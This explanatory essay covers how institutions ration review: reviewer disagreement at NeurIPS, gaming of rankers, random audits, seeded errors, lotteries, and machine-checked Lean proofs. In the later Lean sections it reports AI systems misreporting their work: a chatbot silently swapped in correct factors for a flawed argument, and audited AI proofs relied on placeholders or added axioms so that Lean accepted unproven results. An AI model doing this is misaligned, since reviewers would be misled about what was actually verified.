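A ranker often learns from past decisions, which depend partly on who made them. In Zheng's data, lenient and strict examiners in the same art units had grant rates 28 percentage points apart. In *Luck/Unluck of the Draw*, Tu (2012) examined more than 1.5 million patents and found that some examiners issued disproportionately few per year, while a smaller group issued disproportionately many. The number of patents an examiner issues also depends on workload, so Zheng's grant rates are better evidence of inconsistency.

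In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference measured disagreement between reviewers by giving about 10 percent of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes both experiments. In the second, the reviewers didn't know which papers both committees were reviewing.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
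| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If the conference had repeated its review with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. Many of the disagreements were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 percent. But for 24 papers, all of one committee's reviewers favored acceptance and all of the other's favored rejection.

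If a ranker agrees with reviewers on 77 percent of papers, that shows very little about its accuracy. A program that rejected every paper would have agreed with a NeurIPS committee 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a second committee did, but it wouldn't have found a single good paper.

A model can still be trained on reviewers who disagree at random. If one examiner is unusually strict and another unusually lenient, a model trained on thousands of examiners can learn something like their average, which may be better than either. Zheng's second algorithm seems to have benefited from this. Averaging doesn't help when reviewers share a mistake, such as never checking references, because the model learns the mistake too.

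Growth in submissions doesn't seem to have made conference decisions much more random. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed each year from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold, but estimated disagreement stayed between 20 and 25 percent, with no clear trend. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it underestimated disagreement, so the true level is probably higher. Because conferences also recruited many more reviewers as they grew, the result doesn't show what would happen if each reviewer had 24 times as many papers.

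### Pleasing the ranker

Submitters have a reason to learn the ranking criteria. Patently-O's *PTO* (2007) quotes a comment, reportedly by a patent examiner, about the patent office's quality reviews. The commenter said that applications with long, tidy claims usually passed, while short claims on easily understood inventions got reviewed, and advised attorneys to write long claims.

This is one person's account, but the incentive is plausible. Short claims usually cover more, because each extra detail narrows what the patent protects. The review does some good if attorneys respond by adding details that narrow a claim. But they could also add words that change nothing, which would make the application harder to read and less likely to get a second look.

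A score like Zheng's would be even easier to manipulate. Its most important predictor, the number of earlier patent documents an application cites, accounted for 28.6 percent of its predictive power. An applicant could use AI to add dozens of citations in seconds, and the examiner would have more documents to consider.

Suppose half of the people whose defective work lands in the hypothetical office's riskiest tenth learn to keep it out. Reviewers then catch 54 defects instead of 108, still more than they would by looking quickly at everything. If more than five-sixths of those people learn, reviewers would catch more by choosing submissions at random. The office may not notice, because a fall in detected defects could also mean that submissions have improved.

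Keeping the formula secret slows this down, but submitters can learn from the results of repeated attempts. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. A commenter on the same Patently-O post accused managers of using second reviews to punish particular examiners and of leaving some applications waiting for two or three years. The office kept the results of these reviews out of the public record, so outsiders couldn't check the accusation.

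### Defects that nobody looks for

A ranker trained on past objections can't learn to flag a defect that reviewers never noticed, such as the invented references at NeurIPS. If referees don't look up references, papers with invented ones enter the training data as sound. The ranker then directs reviewers to other papers, where they find more of the defects already recorded in its training data.

Two independent reviews can reveal how much reviewers overlook. If one reviewer finds a defects, another finds b, and both find m of the same ones, the total number is roughly

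a × b ÷ m

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. The formula gives about 169 papers with ethical concerns, of which the committees together flagged 42.

This estimate is very rough because it depends on only three shared papers. It also assumes that every flag was justified and that all concerns were equally easy to notice. The true number would be lower if reviewers often raised different false alarms, and higher if both noticed mainly the obvious cases. In either case, a single reviewer's flags are poor training data for a ranker.

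### Random audits

An office can check its ranking by reviewing some submissions ranked as safe. Suppose it moves 100 of its 1,000 reviews from the lowest-ranked submissions in the riskiest tenth to a random sample of those it would otherwise accept unread. If five of the 100 submissions it stops reviewing are defective, reviewers catch 4.5 fewer defects there on average, while the audits catch about one. The total number of defects caught falls from 108 to about 104.

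The office misses these four defects in exchange for information it can't get from the ranked reviews. Audits include submissions the ranker didn't choose, so they can reveal a kind of defect the ranker hasn't learned to recognize. The office can also retrain the ranker on the results. To find unfamiliar defects, though, auditors need to check more than ordinary reviewers do. If ordinary reviewers skip the bibliography, for example, auditors need to check it to find invented references.

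Audits measure rare defects poorly. If a share p of submissions is defective, the chance that n audits find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming auditors never miss a defect. Setting this to 5 percent gives p close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100 audits without a defect, the office can be 95 percent confident only that the defect rate is below about 3 percent.

| Audits, none of which finds a defect | Highest plausible defect rate | Defects this allows in 9,100 unread submissions |
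|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 273 |
| 300 | 1% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

The hypothetical office has about 85 defective submissions among the 9,100 it doesn't select for review. One hundred audits would find none of them about 43 percent of the time. If the office found none, it still couldn't rule out 273 defects, which is more than there are in the whole stream.

The office can combine audits over time. If it receives a similar batch every month, it would audit 1,200 submissions in a year and find about ten defects, giving an estimated defect rate of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 percent. This is accurate enough to detect that the ranker has become much worse, but it takes a year and assumes that submissions haven't changed in the meantime.

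The same arithmetic applies to a record without incidents. Before Meta lets RADAR approve changes from one of its AI coding routines, the routine must go 60 days without causing an incident. A routine that has made 3,000 changes without an incident could still cause one incident per 1,000 changes. At RADAR's highest limit of 2,000 changes a day, that would be two incidents a day. To establish that an enormously harmful failure happens no more than once in 10,000 submissions, an office would need to audit about 30,000 submissions and find no such failure.

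Audits also deter people who submit in bulk. Any one unselected submission has about a 1 percent chance of an audit, which is too low to worry most people. But if someone sends 100 of them, there is a 67 percent chance that an auditor will read at least one. The office could then give that person's other submissions a full review.

### Seeded errors

Random audits find too few defects to measure reliably how often reviewers miss one. In Jarmak's example, 2 percent of the items in a stream are defective. A random sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100 to 50 percent. An office can oversample suspicious items, but it then has to weight the results to estimate the rate for the whole stream.

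*Seeded errors* let an office test its ranker and reviewers without waiting for real defects to turn up. The hypothetical office could add 50 submissions with known defects to its 10,000. If the ranker puts 30 of them in the riskiest tenth and reviewers catch 27 of those, the ranker flags about 60 percent of such defects and the reviewers catch about 90 percent of the ones they see. With only 50 seeded submissions, the ranker's true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent. But to find 50 real defects, the office would have to audit more than 5,000 unselected submissions.

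The 30 seeded submissions that reach reviewers take time from real ones. If they displace reviews of the lowest-ranked submissions, the office loses one or two catches. It also has to make sure it never accepts a seeded submission by mistake, which could be serious if the submission is a drug patent or a change to a company's software.

Seeding measures only the kinds of defects somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may spot planted errors more easily than real ones, especially if an AI wrote them in a recognizable style. Seeding also doesn't show how many real defects there are. An office therefore also needs random audits, which can turn up problems nobody expected.

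### Lotteries among close cases

Rankings imply more precision than most scores can support. The submission ranked 1,000th gets a full review and the one ranked 1,001st gets none, even though their risks may be practically the same. The office could instead review the top 800, choose 100 more by lottery from the next 200, and use its last 100 reviews for audits. If the riskier half of those 200 submissions contains six defects and the other half five, the lottery would catch about half a defect fewer, on average, than reviewing the riskier half.

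A lottery among borderline submissions makes it less valuable to push a submission just past the cutoff, since the result is still uncertain. It doesn't stop someone from manipulating the score enough to place above the lottery group.

Conferences could decide borderline papers by lottery. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, committees disagreed most about the papers they ranked highest. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. If a second committee would choose mostly different papers, a lottery among good candidates loses little and saves the time spent arguing over them. But authors may accept a rejection more easily when they believe someone judged their work.

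Lotteries can also show whether review helps. Meta could randomly send half of the changes close to RADAR's risk cutoff to a person. Both halves would be equally risky before review, so a difference in later incidents would show what human review adds. Incidents may be so rare that the test would need a very large number of changes, but Meta's system reviews up to 25,000 a day.

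## Requiring submissions that are cheap to check

Ranking and audits help an office allocate its reviewers' time, but each full review still takes as long as before. An institution can shorten the review itself by requiring evidence that a machine or a quick test can verify. This works when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works.

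Like Naito's waiting scheme, this requirement moves work from the reviewer to the submitter, but here the submitter's work produces something the reviewer can use.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where submissions can be made easy to check. People or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including AI-written code, "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

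On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function and prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line a second would need about 4,700 hours to get through it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

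1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people, accept the proof.

One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Using several checkers is worthwhile because a bug in one could let a false proof through, and Lean's kernel has had such a bug.

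Checking a formal proof can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Machine checking can also find errors that human readers missed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version of the proof in Lean. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy departures from the published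 record. One concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

### What people still have to read

Lean checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the author intended. Xena gives the example of a formal statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample.

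That mistake would at least make the theorem impossible to prove, but other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes an AI that wrote 12 to the power 1/7 in Lean. Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression silently became 1.

The reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement. Together, Xena's figures and the sizes of the two finished proofs show how much this varies.

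| Theorem | Lines of Lean in the proof | Lines to read for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million | Almost none that experts hadn't already vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | None, statement only | More than 10,000 |

The 5,600 lines are only about one in 7,700 of the classification's total, but when Xena's post appeared, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The post argues that the proof itself is the best evidence that the definitions are right. If they had left out a real group, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. This reasoning is less reassuring about extra entries, because a theorem stating only that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true if the list included something that didn't belong.

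Sometimes the formal statement is correct but weaker than the paper's. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n.

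The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Szeider checked the Lean statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct for that weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But anyone who needs the paper's exact bound can't rely on the Lean proof.

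Larger gaps are common. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the papers it published that month, but according to Xena, the code in about 38 cases doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects on faster multiplication. A public website marked five of them as proved, but only three had proved the full claim; the other two had proved only special cases.

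Authors can also assume what they are supposed to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Software can easily find these placeholders, but checking added axioms takes more judgment. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but the proof relies on two added axioms that supposedly state known results. If either axiom is even slightly stronger than the known result, the proof may establish nothing.

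An institution can prevent much of this by writing the statement itself. Comparator, one of the tools used on the Riemann proof, takes a file with the required theorem, the submitter's solution and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem once, and Comparator then checks any number of solutions, so additional solutions create almost no human work. This is harder for a journal, because each paper usually has a new theorem.

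AI can help compare a paper's theorem with the Lean version, but it makes mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 percent of one model's positive verdicts were wrong because the Lean statement was weaker than the original. Another model never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4 percent of the results that the code did formalize.

A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the chatbot used the correct factors without saying so and produced a valid proof.

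They found a subtler difference in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate elsewhere therefore still has to check the paper's argument for it, although the difference doesn't show that the estimate is wrong or undermine the machine-checked final theorem.

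### Demonstrations, tests and data

Most submissions outside mathematics can only come with weaker evidence. A software project can require every bug report to include a reproducible demonstration, such as a file that makes the program crash. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, five of which describe real flaws, and a developer needs two hours to investigate each report. Investigating them all would take 200 hours, but if a script runs the demonstrations first and only ten work, the developer needs 20 hours.

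A demonstration can work without revealing a real flaw. The program may crash only because the demonstration uses it in a way its documentation forbids, or the attack may work only for someone who already controls the computer. The reporter could also supply an altered copy of the program, so the project should test its own copy on an isolated machine. Requiring a demonstration also excludes reports of some real flaws, such as crashes that depend on rare timing and are hard to reproduce.

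The usual evidence for a code change is a set of tests. Suppose a shop wants free shipping for orders over $100, but an AI misreads this as $100 or more. It writes the code and tests orders of $50 and $150. Both tests pass, although customers who spend exactly $100 now get free shipping by mistake. Asking the AI for a test at $100 may not help, because it would probably write the test to expect free shipping. For a bug fix, the project can at least require a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

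Tests also cover very few cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so a computer testing a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. A proof covers every input its statement describes. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a Google tool that lets programmers write formal specifications in the comments beside their code and prove that the code meets them. A reviewer could read the specification instead of the code. But if the specification wrongly said "$100 or more", the faulty shipping code would still pass.

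Researchers can supply runnable code and data, which let a journal confirm that the analysis produces the published numbers, but the analysis may still be misleading. An author who runs 20 independent tests on random data, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, has a 64 percent chance of at least one apparently significant result, and the code will reproduce that result. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment for Epoch AI might also have passed, since rerunning it with the same tight answer limit could have reproduced the same failures. Evidence therefore needs to be decisive as well as easy to check, as You et al. stress in their case for verification-first review.

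### Correct results that may not matter

Even when a proof is certain to be correct, a referee still has to judge whether the result is new and interesting. Suppose this takes 5 hours and checking the proof takes 15. If the author supplies a Lean proof and the referee needs an hour to read its statement, the total falls from 20 hours to 6. The journal can then handle 3.3 times as many papers, but if submissions grow by 30 percent a year, they will use up that gain in 4.6 years.

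Fortnow expected this change in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). He thought referees might spend less time on proofs and more on merit, and that journals might eventually refuse papers without verified proofs. Such a rule wouldn't stop people from submitting correct but useless theorems. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a session in which an AI produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, none of which helped prove the intended result.

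A result's importance can depend on the reader's purpose. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it is useless in practice for any input a computer can store. The refutation is still important in theory because many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis.

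Novelty needs a separate check too, since Lean will accept a proof of a result published in a journal 50 years ago. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) includes the historical claims made for a result among the things auditors must examine.

Someone can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis poses the same problem on a much larger scale, because Alpöge released it as code with only a four-page note (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

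STOC requires authors to explain their papers on video, which tests some of this understanding. Understanding can also come later, as when two researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) within days of the first. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month after the first.

### What a patent applicant could supply

Patent law has no mechanical test for obviousness, but applicants could do some of the examiner's preparation. They could submit a search report listing the databases they searched, the terms they used and the documents they found. They could also supply a chart comparing each feature of their claims with the closest prior art.

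Suppose a chart compares ten features with 20 documents. The examiner can check an entry that cites paragraph 12 of a document for a feature by reading that paragraph, but may have to read the whole document to check an entry that marks the feature as absent. Applicants benefit from falsely marking features as absent, so they have more reason to falsify the entries that are harder to check.

The search report has a similar weakness, because an examiner can't tell from it what a better search would have found. The office could repeat one search in ten and penalize applicants who missed an obvious document. If a search takes an examiner 10 hours, these audits would take an average of one hour per application and save up to nine. But the office grants patents by default, so any relevant document missing from an unaudited report could lead to an invalid patent.

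Even a perfect chart wouldn't have settled Oetiker's case, because a reviewer would still have had to judge whether someone working on clamps would have looked at garment fasteners.

Evidence against a patent is often easier to check, since a single earlier document can show that a claim isn't new. Competitors have a reason to supply such a document, and an office could ask them to mark where it discloses each feature. Critics in mathematics can also supply evidence that is easier to check. Bernstein (2026) pointed to three researchers who had apparently answered a proposed algorithm with a computer-checked proof that the resources it needs, relative to its chance of success, grow exponentially.

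### Work that is hard to formalize

Requiring machine-checked proofs could exclude good work that is hard to formalize. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof about randomized algorithms. One step is so obvious that he didn't mention it when he explained the proof in January 2025, but it is very complicated to formalize in Lean. A journal that required a Lean proof might lose such a paper over a detail that no referee would question.

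AI is weakening this objection. Before Fortnow published his post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, and he added that readers should "maybe ignore this whole post". Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although people had expected the work to take years. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Authors can reuse its definitions, so their statements should be shorter and easier to check once experts have vetted the library.

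These examples come from companies with a lot of computing power, and an independent mathematician may not be able to afford the same help. Formalization also does little for research that depends on measurements. For example, Lean can check a calculation in a drug trial but can't confirm that the patients took the drug.

A journal could encourage machine-checked proofs without requiring them. Suppose half of its 1,000 submissions include one, and this cuts the review time for each from 20 hours to 6. The journal would save 7,000 hours, enough to give each of the other 500 papers 14 more hours of review.
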